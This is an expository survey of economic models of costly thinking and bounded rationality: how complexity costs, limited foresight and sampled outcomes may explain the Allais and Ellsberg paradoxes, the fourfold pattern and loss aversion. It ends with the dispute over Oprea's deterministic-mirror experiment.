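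In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) assumes only that people's choices don't require solving problems that computer scientists believe to be fundamentally hard, without adding a cost of thinking. If such choices also satisfy the expected utility axioms, they look like choice bracketing, or making several decisions separately and ignoring how they interact. With 40 yes-or-no decisions, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations to compare, but someone who brackets makes only 40 comparisons. When the decisions do interact, a person with limited computing power can do better with a rule of thumb that violates the axioms, so violating them isn't necessarily a sign of poor choice.

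### Problems that are hard in a measurable way

The knapsack problem shows how interactions between options make a choice hard. Suppose a bag can hold 10 kilograms. A tent weighs 6 kilograms and is worth 9, while a stove and a sleeping bag each weigh 5 kilograms and are each worth 7. The tent is worth the most per kilogram, but it leaves no room for either of the others. The best choice is the stove and the sleeping bag, which are worth 14 together. All the weights and values are visible, so there is nothing to search for. Three items have only 8 combinations, but 12 items have 4,096, and nobody knows a method that solves every large knapsack problem quickly.

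*Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty* (Bossaerts, 2026) reviews two decades of research on how people handle computationally hard problems. Computer scientists classify problems by difficulty, and can also identify which instances of the same problem are harder. People's effort and performance appear to vary with both kinds of difficulty. This gives modellers a measure of difficulty that is independent of the choices they are trying to explain, unlike β and a fitted search cost, which are estimated from those choices.

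The evidence in the review also suggests that people don't decide in advance how much effort to spend on a hard choice. Early brain signals, for example, didn't correlate with measures of the instance's difficulty. This counts against models in which the chooser sets the amount of thinking at the start. It fits better with models in which the chooser follows a procedure and finds out along the way how long it takes.

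### The regress

All the cost models in this section assume that the chooser thinks the right amount, given the cost of thinking. But working out the right amount also takes thought, and is usually harder than the original problem. Someone choosing among ten sums can calculate all ten, but to find the best plan for working through them, they have more than 3.6 million possible orders to consider, even before deciding when to stop. Weitzman's rule avoids this, but few problems have such a rule.

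Lipman asks why people would choose procedures perfectly if they choose options imperfectly because choosing well is costly. The modeller could add a cost for choosing a procedure, but would then have to explain how people choose a way of choosing procedures, and so on without end.

Lipman treats the regress as a problem for the modeller, who starts with a list of the options, here the $100 and the payment that depends on the 500-digit number. The chooser may be unsure what the payment is worth, so the modeller adds the ways of finding out, such as dividing by small primes or using a calculator. The chooser may also be unsure whether the calculator can handle 500 digits, so the modeller adds the ways of finding that out, such as reading the manual. Each round adds new options and new uncertainty about them. Lipman asks whether there is a complete list, one that contains every way the chooser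 could resolve their doubts about anything on it.

Repeating the process for every finite number of rounds generally isn't enough. A procedure could use a calculation from round one, then one from round two, and so on for as long as it runs. Because it draws on every round, no single round contains it, and it has to go on the list after all of them. Adding it creates new uncertainty, and the process starts again. Lipman proves that the list eventually stops growing if the modeller continues far enough beyond the first infinity, using the infinite ordinal numbers of set theory.

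The proof needs a limit on how much a single calculation can reveal. Without that limit, there would be at least as many calculations as there are sets of possible states. A collection always has more subsets than members, so there would be more calculations than states, and the states could never describe all the uncertainty about the calculations.

Lipman assumes that once the list is complete, the chooser takes whatever looks best to them. Taking anything else would be odd, since every way of reconsidering is already on the list. The infinite construction only shows that a consistent model is possible, and the chooser doesn't go through it.

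This removes the contradiction that Savage feared, but it supports much less than most cost models assume. Lipman proves that a complete list exists but doesn't show how to construct one for any real problem. He also takes the chooser's first impressions of the options as given, and they can be completely wrong. Someone who guesses because they wrongly believe that every calculator is unreliable is choosing optimally in Lipman's sense. Halpern and Pass can accommodate such mistakes by letting the chooser hold false beliefs about algorithms. A modeller who calculates the best trade-off from the true costs and benefits needs a further argument for expecting people to find it.

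### Does anybody have to do the optimising?

The optimisation may exist only in the observer's description, because a chooser can follow Ortega and Braun's choice rule without maximising anything, by drawing options from habit until they accept one. If the stakes in the earlier three-option example are multiplied by 2.5, the chooser rejects mediocre options more often, and the average search rises from 3.2 draws to 4.9. The chooser thinks longer about a more important choice without having decided to. The description leaves out where β and the target u\* come from, and whether they suit the chooser's circumstances.

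Ergin and Sarver give a similar answer for their model. They start with properties of people's preferences and derive the optimising chooser from them, so the optimisation describes people's choices and isn't an extra task they perform. They add that someone who also thinks about how to think would have preferences of the same form, so no choice between menus could reveal the difference. Ortoleva runs into the same limit, because preferences between menus already reflect the thinking that went into comparing them. To isolate that thinking, Ortoleva would need preferences over menus of menus.

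Diasakos argues that people do eventually choose, so any chain of thinking about thinking must have ended after finitely many steps. That is true, but a person could have stopped because they were bored or had run out of time, so the fact that they stopped doesn't show that they stopped at the right point.

An "as if" description is useful only if it predicts what people will do when the problem changes, and the evidence so far that such descriptions can do this is mixed. Karle and colleagues had to assume very different search costs for the same task when prices changed, and the parameters of Dean and Neligh's revised cost function differed between experiments.

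Other researchers have looked for a shortcut that people could actually use. The idea of counting the cost of computation goes back at least to 1952, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote that "less good methods may therefore sometimes be preferred", as Halpern and Pass note. Around 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed estimating the value of one more step of computation as if the chooser would have to act straight after it:

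value of a step = E[utility of the option that will then look best] − utility of the option that looks best now − cost of the step.

The chooser keeps thinking while the estimated benefit of further thought exceeds its estimated cost. These estimates can come from experience with similar problems, so they take little effort to make. Because the chooser doesn't try to optimise them, there is no infinite regress of deciding how much to think about how much to think.

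The shortcut goes wrong when a step is useful only in combination with a later one. Suppose each step in Diasakos's tree costs 1 and the chooser estimates its gain correctly. The second step gains 2.5, so the chooser takes it. The third gains nothing by itself, so they stop with a plan worth 7.5, even though the third and fourth steps together would gain 3.75 at a cost of 2. Gabaix and colleagues' directed cognition is the same kind of shortcut, and it predicted people's first moves better than Weitzman's optimal rule did. That is some evidence that people do think one step at a time and make the mistakes that result.

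People may also follow learned or inherited rules instead of deciding on each occasion how much to think. If working out a good rule costs 50 and the rule saves 0.5 each time, the savings cover the cost after 100 uses. People don't have to make this calculation, since they can copy a rule from others or keep using one because it has worked. Lipman points out that evolutionary models don't assume optimal behaviour, but do need assumptions about the behaviour that evolution works on. A rule also won't necessarily suit a new situation, which may be why the students in Caplin, Dean and Martin's experiment searched longer through larger menus.

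### Why call it optimisation?

Many of Simon's followers object to describing any of this as optimisation. Friedman (1998), reviewing Ariel Rubinstein's book *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, compares "bounded rationality" to an inkblot in which different economists see different things. Some, including Simon, see it as a call to study how people actually make choices and learn from their mistakes. For them, a formula that matches the final choice but not the steps leading to it leaves out the process they want to study.

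The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who developed Simon's approach by studying simple rules of thumb, argues that adding thinking costs makes the theory less realistic. Besides knowing what every option is worth, as in the classical theory, the chooser now has to know what every way of thinking costs and how much it would help. Diasakos mentions the related complaint that economists end up giving ordinary people the abilities and software of econometricians. Ortoleva effectively accepts that a thinking-averse chooser is different from a boundedly rational one, describing the former as a standard agent with an unusual cost.

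Ortoleva argues that an agent with thinking costs thinks harder when the incentives are better, while a boundedly rational one doesn't respond to incentives. This is unfair to Simon, in whose theory aspiration levels rise and fall with experience. But cost models do add a way to work out how far an aspiration level should move when the stakes or costs change, which Simon's theory lacks. An optimal searcher lowers the reservation utility as soon as the search cost k rises, while a satisficer might keep the old standard until several long searches had shown that it was no longer worth it.

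The two accounts therefore differ most just after a change. Caplin, Dean and Martin's students failed to lower their reservation level under an unfamiliar payment scheme, while the strong chess players in Howard's study divided their time well in a game they already knew. Both results are easier to explain if people learn how much to think than if they work it out each time.

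## Which departures from expected utility can thinking costs produce?

The best-known failures of expected utility theory come from choices between lotteries, even though the chooser can see all the numbers and has nothing to search for. Thinking costs might explain these failures, because the chooser still has to combine the numbers.

### The anomalies

Maurice Allais's paradox consists of two choices, usually given with these amounts:

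| Pair | Safer lottery | Riskier lottery |
|---|---|---|
| First | $1 million for certain | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Many people take the safer lottery in the first pair and the riskier one in the second. Under expected utility, the riskier lottery has the same advantage in both pairs:

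0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0) − 0.11u($1m).

The two pairs of lotteries differ only in an 89 per cent chance that both lotteries in a pair share, which pays $1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second. Under expected utility, a person should therefore take the riskier lottery in both pairs or the safer one in both.

In Daniel Ellsberg's paradox, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first suggests that they think black is less likely than red, and the second suggests that they think it is more likely.

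The fourfold pattern concerns the certainty equivalent, the sure amount a person values as much as a lottery. In a 1992 study by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the typical person valued a 5 per cent chance of $100 at $14 and a 95 per cent chance at $78. People took risks for unlikely gains and avoided them for likely ones. With losses, they did the reverse.

Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, often about twice as heavily. Someone who gives losses double weight refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $150.

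People also refuse small, slightly favourable bets, and the economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that expected utility can't plausibly explain this. Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 at any wealth below $350,000. Each further $105 must then be worth at most 100/105 as much to them as the $105 before it. After $10,000 of gains, another $105 is worth about 1 per cent as much as the first. Starting from $340,000, this person would have to refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or winning $635,670, which almost anybody would accept.

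### A charge for every possible outcome

Puri (2025), in *Simplicity and Risk*, adds one term to expected utility. A lottery with n possible outcomes is worth

Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ) − C(n),

where C(1) is zero and C never falls as n grows. To apply this to the Allais lotteries, let u be 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 1.2 for $5 million, and let C(3) be 0.03.

| Lottery | Expected utility | Value after the cost |
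|---|---|---|
| $1 million for certain | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% chance of $5 million, 89% of $1 million | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| 11% chance of $1 million | 0.11 | 0.11 − C(2) |
| 10% chance of $5 million | 0.12 | 0.12 − C(2) |

In both pairs, the riskier lottery's expected utility is higher by 0.01. The cost reverses the first choice but not the second, because both lotteries in the second pair have two outcomes, so C(2) cancels. Any C(3) above 0.01 gives the same result, so the explanation doesn't depend on a precise value.

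When two lotteries have the same number of outcomes, Puri's formula ranks them as expected utility does. This fits Fudenberg and Puri's observation in *Simplicity and Probability Weighting in Choice under Risk* (2022) that people violate expected utility far less often when both lotteries have three outcomes than when one has fewer outcomes than the other. They also note that prominent experiments on the appeal of certainty used only two-outcome lotteries, so a preference for fewer outcomes could explain the results equally well.

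Puri tested the theory directly. The preregistered plan (Puri, 2022) called for lotteries with 2, 4, 8 or 16 outcomes and otherwise similar distributions. People demanded a larger risk premium when the lotteries were more complex. According to *Simplicity and Risk*, none of the rival theories, which included expected utility, prospect theory and rational inattention, fully accounted for the results.

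A fixed cost also explains why people refuse small bets. An even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 gains $2.50 on average, so anyone for whom C(2) is worth $3 refuses it, even if every dollar has the same value to them. The same person would accept an even chance of losing $4,000 or winning $635,670. But they would also accept an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $1,050, which gains $25 on average and which many people would refuse. This behavior differs from loss aversion because a person with this cost would be equally unwilling to swap a sure $1,000 for an even chance of $900 or $1,105, where both outcomes are gains.

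The theory accounts for only half of the fourfold pattern. C(2) lowers the value of every two-outcome lottery relative to a sure amount, so it can't explain why someone would pay $14 for a 5 per cent chance of $100. Fudenberg and Puri (2023), in *Evaluating and Extending Theories of Choice Under Risk*, therefore combined the theory with cumulative prospect theory, in which people overweight small probabilities. They asked 201 people for certainty equivalents of 30 lotteries with two, four or six outcomes. The combination predicted new answers better than either theory alone and nearly as well as machine learning. It also accurately predicted how often people in earlier studies had made Allais-type choices. But the risk-seeking half of the fourfold pattern still comes from the probability weights, which the cost of complexity doesn't explain.

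The main objection to a charge per outcome is that it can make people reject a lottery whose every outcome is better. An experiment by Douglas Bernheim and Charles Sprenger suggests how large the charge is. People valued a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of $30 and a 60 per cent chance of $20. When the experimenters split the $20 outcome into equal chances of $19.50 and $20.50, the average certainty equivalent fell by 47 cents, while expected utility predicts a fall of less than one cent.

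Suppose considering a third outcome costs 47 cents. A person who holds the original lottery should refuse to trade it for a 40 per cent chance of $30.10, a 30 per cent chance of $20.10 and a 30 per cent chance of $20.20. The new lottery pays more whatever happens, but only by 13 cents on average, which is less than the cost of considering the extra outcome.

This prediction has some empirical support. Puri found that people chose dominated lotteries more often when the lotteries were more complex, and Fudenberg and Puri cite evidence that traders pay more for simple two-outcome options than for alternatives that dominate them. The theory is harder to defend as an account of thinking costs. When the two lotteries are side by side, seeing that one is better in every case takes very little thought, but the theory still applies a penalty for the third outcome.

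### Charging for the probabilities

Dong and Mononen (2026), in *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk*, ask which patterns of choice would justify subtracting a complexity cost at all. In their general formula, a lottery P is worth its expected utility minus c(P), where c depends on the list of probabilities but not on the prizes attached to them. Two axioms do most of the work:

- Branch cancellation: if two lotteries give the same prize with the same probability, replacing that prize in both leaves the ranking unchanged. The old and new prizes must differ from all the others in the two lotteries.
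- Dominance within a tree: if two lotteries have the same list of probabilities, the chooser prefers the one with better prizes.

The chooser must also rank all lotteries consistently, and the ranking must satisfy some continuity conditions. Mixing two lotteries that have matching probabilities with the same new prize must not change how the chooser ranks them. To get a cost that depends only on the number of outcomes, Dong and Mononen drop continuity in probabilities and add other conditions, including independence for lotteries with the same possible prizes. They also give a counterexample to Puri's theorem, with preferences that satisfy all of Puri's stated axioms but don't fit the formula.

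So far, c need not be a cost, since it could be negative for someone who enjoys gambling. Dong and Mononen therefore assume that mixing a lottery with a worse one never produces a lottery better than the original. If utility has no upper or lower limit, this assumption implies that c is never negative and never falls when an outcome splits in two.

One possible cost c is a constant γ times the lottery's entropy. In the first Allais pair, the riskier lottery has an entropy of 0.38, so any γ above about 0.026 makes the sure million more attractive. In the second pair, the riskier lottery has slightly less entropy than the safer one (0.33 against 0.35), so the cost reinforces the usual choice of the riskier lottery. Unlike a fixed cost per outcome, the entropy cost barely rises when a very unlikely outcome is added.

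Branch cancellation does not rule out the Allais paradox. The two pairs of lotteries differ only in the prize for a shared 89 per cent chance, but that prize also occurs elsewhere in the lotteries. In the first pair, the 89 per cent chance of $1 million merges with the remaining 11 per cent to make a certainty. If the shared prize were $2 million in one pair and $3 million in the other, nothing would merge, and people should make the same choice in both pairs. An experiment that found different choices would refute every cost of this form.

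Dong and Mononen also apply the formula to insurance. Suppose a policyholder may lose nothing, $1,000 or $5,000, and pays the first $1,001 of any loss. The policyholder's final loss is then nothing, $1,000 or $1,001. Lowering the deductible by a dollar merges the last two outcomes and makes the policy simpler. With a charge per outcome, the gain from merging is the same however likely the losses are. Dong and Mononen also consider a cost equal to γ times one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. With this cost, the gain is 2γ times the product of the two losses' probabilities, which is 0.02γ if each loss has a 10 per cent chance and only 0.0002γ if each has a 1 per cent chance. Demand for different policies could therefore show which cost is closer to the truth.

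### Distance from a sure thing

In both of these theories, a coin flip for $100 is exactly as complex as a coin flip for one cent. Principi (2026), in *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity*, measures complexity by how badly a single outcome summarises the lottery:

C(P) = the smallest value, over all outcomes x, of Σ P(y)·d(x, y),

where d(x, y) is how different x and y seem to the chooser. For money and ordinary distances, the best summary is the median, and C is the average distance from it. An even chance of winning or losing $100 has a complexity of 100. A lottery over a hundred evenly spaced amounts between a loss and a gain of 50 cents scores about 0.25, although it has fifty times as many outcomes.

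Principi derives this measure from seven axioms about which lotteries a person finds more complex. The complexity ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous, and sure outcomes must be the simplest lotteries. Mixing two equally complex lotteries must never produce a simpler one.

The next three axioms use a lottery's best approximation, which is the sure outcome that simplifies the lottery most when mixed with it half and half. If two lotteries share a best approximation, their mixtures must share it too, and no mixture may be more complex than the more complex of the two. If two lotteries are equally complex, replacing the same fraction of each with its own best approximation must keep them equally complex. Finally, adding probability to one outcome of a 50–50 lottery must never make it more complex than giving that probability to a third outcome would. A ranking satisfies all seven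 axioms exactly when some distance d generates it, and d is unique up to scale.

Principi predicts choices by subtracting λC(P) from a lottery's expected utility, where C(P) is the lottery's complexity. If d is the gap in utility between two outcomes, and the Allais prizes have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.2, the certain prize in the first pair is worth 1. The riskier lottery has a complexity of 0.10 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.03, so it is worth 1.01 − 0.03λ, which is less than 1 if λ is above ⅓. In the second pair, the lotteries are worth 0.11(1 − λ) and 0.12(1 − λ), so the riskier one is worth more if λ is below 1. Any λ between ⅓ and 1 therefore produces the Allais paradox.

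These values of λ also avoid the objection to a charge per outcome. Principi proves that a chooser never prefers a dominated lottery if improving an outcome always raises utility by at least |λ| times the distance d. With this d, the condition requires λ to be between −1 and 1.

The theory also allows a chooser to refuse a small bet and accept a large one. With utility in dollars and λ = 0.4, an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 is worth 2.50 − 0.4 × 102.50, or −$38.50, so the chooser refuses it. The $4,000 bet is worth about $188,000, so the chooser accepts it. The effect resembles loss aversion, because each dollar below the median outcome has a weight of 1 + λ and each dollar above it has a weight of 1 − λ. When λ = ⅓, a dollar below the median counts twice as much as a dollar above it.

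It is less clear that λC measures a cost of thinking. For money, C is a measure of spread, and a coin flip for $100 has spread but is very easy to understand. A chooser who just dislikes spread would behave identically to one with complexity aversion, which Principi calls "a cognitive component of risk aversion". With a positive λ and a utility function that doesn't curve upwards, the chooser always prefers a lottery's average payoff to the lottery, so the model again can't produce the risk-seeking half of the fourfold pattern.

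Bernheim and Sprenger's experiment is also evidence against the distance measure. Splitting $20 into $19.50 and $20.50 raises C from 4.0 to 4.1. If utility is in dollars and λ is below 1, the value should therefore fall by less than 10 cents. It fell by 47 cents, with a standard error of 11 cents. A cost based on the probabilities fits this result better.

### What a fixed β can do

Ortega and Braun also use their formula for the net value of a choice, (ln Z)/β, as a certainty equivalent, measured in utility. The lottery's own probabilities take the place of the prior habit:

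V(P) = (1/β) ln Σ P(x)·exp(βu(x)).

As β approaches zero, V approaches expected utility. A large positive β moves V towards the utility of the best outcome, and a large negative β moves it towards the utility of the worst.

With β fixed, this formula can't produce the Allais paradox. The logarithm doesn't affect the order, so the chooser ranks lotteries by the average of exp(βu) if β is positive and by the average of −exp(βu) if β is negative. Either average is linear in the probabilities, so it is an expected utility with a utility function different from u and satisfies the independence axiom.

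With the utilities used above, a chooser with β = −1 takes the riskier lottery in both Allais pairs, and one with β = −2 takes the safer lottery in both. To produce the paradox, β has to be −2 in the first pair and −1 in the second. Ortega and Braun concede that the Allais paradox is less straightforward than the Ellsberg paradox, and suggest that β may change with the context or that another bias may be involved.

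Rabin's argument applies to the formula too. If utility is measured in dollars, someone whose β is negative enough that they refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 will also refuse to risk $4,000 on a coin flip, however large the prize.

The formula does produce the Ellsberg paradox if the chooser applies a negative β to their uncertainty about the urn. Suppose the 60 unknown balls are either all black or all yellow, with equal probability, and winning is worth 1. The chooser works out the chance of winning for each possible urn, then combines the two chances using β = −3.

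| Bet | Chance if the 60 are black | Chance if the 60 are yellow | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Black | 0.67 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Black or yellow | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Red or yellow | 0.33 | 1 | 0.52 |

The chooser prefers red to black, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", as most people do. Any negative β gives this pattern, because it lowers the value of bets whose chances depend on the urn. The result depends on keeping the two stages separate. If the chooser applied β to the final outcome instead, red and black would each give a one-in-three chance of winning and so have the same value.

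However, this explanation has little to do with costly thinking. A limited ability to compute corresponds to a positive β, and with β = 3 the bet on black would be worth 0.48, more than the bet on red. A negative β describes a pessimist who suspects that the urn was filled to make them lose.

### What people miss by not looking ahead

Diasakos models a person who looks a limited number of steps ahead in a decision tree and assumes the worst about everything beyond them. Diasakos applies this model to three puzzles.

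The first departure is that people's choices can depend on whether they commit before or after a chance event, which makes no difference under expected utility. In an experiment by Robin Cubitt and colleagues, people had a one-in-four chance of getting past a first draw, and otherwise received nothing. Those who got past it could take 10 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of 16. Up to 70 per cent chose the certain 10 when they decided after the first draw, but only 43 per cent did when they had to commit before it.

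Diasakos argues that the timing of the choice changes how much thinking is worth. Suppose the certain 10 is in fact better than the gamble by 0.4 in utility. Before the first draw, choosing correctly gains only 0.1 on average, because three times out of four the choice never matters. If thinking costs 0.2, people will think after the draw but not before it, and those who don't think are indifferent. This explains why fewer people chose the 10 in advance, but indifferent people should split about evenly, so at least half of the group should still have chosen it. Only 43 per cent did, so either the result was partly chance or something else made people favour the gamble.

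John Hey and Paradiso asked people how much they would pay to play such games. Fifty-six per cent valued committing in advance and choosing later equally, and about a third would pay more for the version with commitment. Diasakos's model can fit these results too if we assume that thinking costs the majority nothing and costs the others less when they commit in advance, but the model doesn't predict those costs.

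The second puzzle is diversification bias. Itamar Simonson let students choose from six snacks for three weekly classes. When they chose all three snacks at the first class, 64 per cent picked three different ones, but when they chose one each week, only 9 per cent did. Daniel Read and George Loewenstein repeated the test on Halloween with two kinds of chocolate bar. Every child who chose two bars at one house took one of each, compared with 48 per cent of those who chose one bar at each of two houses.

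In Diasakos's version there are two snacks and two weeks. On average, repeating a snack is worth 10 and having one of each is worth 9. A person who doesn't think about the second week assumes the worst about it, and so plans to have one of each. If thinking ahead costs more than 1, they keep this plan. Someone who chooses weekly starts with the same plan but can abandon it in the second week, when they know what they feel like eating. The model therefore explains why choosing weekly corrects the mistake but, as Diasakos acknowledges, not why the mistake is variety. Choosing variety is a mistake here only because the example assumes that it is worse on average.

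The third puzzle is Rabin's. A person has to spread their wealth over three periods of life, and planning beyond the first is costly. When a bet is small, they don't plan. They set aside enough for the lowest possible consumption later and treat the rest as money to spend now, so $100 is a large part of what they think they have. A chance of winning $635,670 makes planning worthwhile, so they judge that bet against their whole wealth.

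The numbers needed are extreme. With the logarithmic utility that Diasakos uses, a person refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 only if the money they consider available is at most 100 × 105/5 = $2,100. To refuse the same bet, someone with $340,000 would have to regard at least $337,900 as reserved for bare subsistence.

### A few imagined outcomes

Two of the mechanisms described so far can make people overpay for long shots. A positive β does, but it also makes them overpay for likely gains. Diasakos argues that a huge jackpot can make people overpay by leading them to plan further ahead, though this wouldn't explain overpaying for a 5 per cent chance of $100. Imagining only a few of a lottery's outcomes might produce the whole fourfold pattern, but not if people imagine outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. Someone who imagined ten outcomes of the riskier lottery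 in the first Allais pair this way would miss the 1 per cent chance of nothing about 90 per cent of the time, and so would think the lottery safer than it is.

In 2018 Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and Ming Hsu proposed that people imagine extreme outcomes more often than they occur. They argued that this makes good use of limited time, because missing an extreme outcome most distorts the estimate of a lottery's average utility. In a simple version, the chance of imagining an outcome is proportional to its probability times the distance of its utility from that average. The person then averages the imagined outcomes, giving less weight to those that come to mind too often.

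A 5 per cent chance of $100 is worth $5 on average. Each outcome's probability times its distance from that average is 0.05 × 95 = 4.75 for winning and 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 for not winning, so the person imagines each half the time. With many draws, the weights correct for imagining wins too often. With two draws, both are wins one time in four, and the person values the lottery at $100 because they have imagined nothing else. Both are zeros one time in four, and the person values it at $0. In the remaining half of cases they imagine one of each, and the weights give the right answer, $5. The average valuation is therefore (0.25 × 100) + (0.25 × 0) + (0.5 × 5) = $27.50.

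| Lottery | Average payoff | Typical valuation (Tversky and Kahneman) | Two draws | Three draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $14 | $27.50 | $17 |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $78 | $72.50 | $83 |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$27.50 | −$17 |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 | −$72.50 | −$83 |

This is the whole fourfold pattern, with the same number of draws in every row and no curvature in utility. The bias shrinks with more draws, so people who think longer should come closer to the average payoff.

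The Allais paradox is less robust in this version. With two draws, the riskier lottery in the first pair has an average valuation of 0.98, just below the sure million, while the riskier lottery in the second pair averages 0.36 against 0.31 for the safer one. With three draws, the 0.98 rises to 1.01 and the paradox disappears. Even bets show no bias because both outcomes are equally far from the average, so loss aversion needs another explanation. The person must also have a rough idea of the average before imagining any outcomes, even though the average is what they are trying to estimate.

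### Derived or merely accommodated

An anomaly follows from a mechanism if one setting of the mechanism's parameters produces all the choices involved. If the parameters have to change from one choice to the next, the mechanism only accommodates the anomaly. Diasakos's explanations of timing and diversification are closer to accommodation, because they let thinking costs differ freely between the versions of each problem.

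| Mechanism | Allais | Ellsberg | Fourfold pattern | Refusing small bets but accepting large ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per outcome (Puri) | Derives | No | Derives the risk-averse half | Derives |
| Cost of the probabilities (Dong and Mononen) | Derives, for instance with entropy | No | Derives the risk-averse half | Derives |
| Distance from a sure outcome (Principi) | Derives if λ is between ⅓ and 1 | No | Derives the risk-averse half | Derives |
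| Certainty equivalent with β (Ortega and Braun) | Only if β changes between pairs | Derives if β is negative | Only if β changes sign | Only if β changes with the stakes |
| Limited foresight (Diasakos) | No | No | Only the appeal of long shots with huge prizes | Only with a suitable cost and a very large reserve |
| A few imagined outcomes | Derives with one or two draws | No | Derives | No |

Four of the six mechanisms can produce the Allais paradox, so observing it is weak evidence for any one of them. Small changes to a lottery distinguish the mechanisms better. Splitting one prize into two that differ by a dollar should affect choices a good deal if each outcome adds a thinking cost, and very little if the cost depends on how far apart the prizes are.

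## Do the known anomalies of risky choice come from difficulty or from risk?

If people misjudge lotteries because lotteries are hard to evaluate, they should also misjudge riskless options that are equally hard to evaluate. Ryan Oprea tested this in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (2024) by keeping the description of each lottery but making it pay a fixed amount. Participants still showed the fourfold pattern and loss aversion. Critics replied within months that many participants had misunderstood the task, and the two sides still disagree about how to interpret the data.

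### One hundred boxes

Participants read about sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes hold $25 and 10 hold nothing. Under the lottery rule, the computer opens one box at random and pays what is inside, so the participant has a 90 per cent chance of $25. Under the other rule, it opens all the boxes, adds up the contents and divides by 100, so the participant gets 0.9 × $25 = $22.50 for certain. Oprea calls the certain payment the deterministic mirror of the lottery.

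Oprea used a price list to measure how much people valued each set of boxes. Each row of the list offers a choice between the boxes and a sure amount, which rises by $1 from row to row. The row where a person switches from the boxes to the sure amount gives their valuation. The computer may pay out any row, so people have a reason to choose what they want in every one.

A person who dislikes risk can value the lottery at $18 without making a mistake, but valuing the mirror at $18 is a mistake whatever their tastes, because it means taking a sure amount from $18 to $22 instead of a sure $22.50.

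Each participant valued 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors, with the order of the two groups chosen at random. Eight sets of boxes tested the fourfold pattern, with 10, 25, 75 or 90 boxes holding either a gain or a loss of $25. Two sets had 50 such boxes. The last two tested loss aversion. Half the boxes held a loss of $10 or $15 and half held a gain of X, and the participant chose how large X had to be before they would take the boxes over nothing. With a loss of $10 and an X of $16, the mirror pays (16 − 10)/2 = $3 for sure, so a participant who turns it down can't be avoiding a loss.

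The main version had 184 participants from the online platform Prolific. With four other versions, the total was 673.

### Nearly the same mistakes

Participants made much the same errors with mirrors as with lotteries. They overvalued mirrors with a few full boxes and undervalued mirrors with many, and did the reverse with losses. Oprea added up the deviations from the average payoff that ran in the usual direction. By this measure, the fourfold pattern was 97 per cent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 80 per cent as strong. In nine of the ten tasks that tested the two anomalies, the difference between lotteries and mirrors was not statistically significant.

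The same people also tended to make the errors in both lotteries and mirrors. The correlation across participants was 0.62 for deviations in the usual direction and 0.68 for the size of deviations in any direction. Oprea classified 82 per cent of participants as showing the pattern in mirrors. Only 14 per cent showed it in lotteries but not in mirrors, which is what everyone should do if the pattern came purely from attitudes to risk.

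Arithmetic doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. To make it easier, one version with 90 people used 4 boxes instead of 100 and, in some tasks, a prize of $20 instead of $25. The results hardly changed. Oprea suggests that people avoid the effort of setting the problem up properly, which is the same however easy the sum is. In another version, 100 people reported a value directly instead of working through a list. This change altered the valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did.

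### What careless answers can produce

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed the data and blamed a confusing design for the results. Participants answered four multiple-choice questions about each payment rule just before valuing the boxes under that rule, and 75 per cent got at least one wrong. The other 25 per cent largely valued mirrors at their correct average and lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

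Participants also preferred obviously worse options 5 to 10 times as often as in earlier studies. Uri Simonsohn reports on the blog Data Colada that 21 per cent gave incoherent valuations, such as valuing a 10 per cent chance of $25 more than a 90 per cent chance of it, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier experiments. Even among participants who had answered every question correctly, the rate was 12.4 per cent, higher than in the full sample of any earlier study.

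Careless answers can produce the fourfold pattern by themselves. A person who picks a row at random from a list running from $0 to $25 gives $12.50 on average. Suppose 30 per cent of participants do this with the mirrors and the rest answer correctly:

| Boxes | Correct value of the mirror | Mean answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 with a gain of $25 | $2.50 | $5.50 | $2.50 |
| 90 with a gain of $25 | $22.50 | $19.50 | $22.50 |
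| 10 with a loss of $25 | −$2.50 | −$5.50 | −$2.50 |
| 90 with a loss of $25 | −$22.50 | −$19.50 | −$22.50 |

The means show the whole fourfold pattern, although nobody in the example distorts a probability. Loss aversion can appear in the same way if the middle of the list for X is well above the size of the loss. And if the same people are careless with both lotteries and mirrors, their deviations will correlate across the two. The revised abstract in Wu (2025), in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, dated July 2025, attributes the fourfold pattern, loss aversion and the correlation to noise of this kind. (The AER is the *American Economic Review*, which published Oprea's experiment.)

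### Means and medians

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, looked again at the people who had made no errors on the questions. Their median valuations of mirrors were indeed at or near the correct values. But their mean valuations still deviated in the direction prospect theory predicts in every task that tested it, and the correlation between valuations of lotteries and mirrors was about as strong as before. Oprea argues that the median describes these data badly because a small shift in the answers would have moved it.

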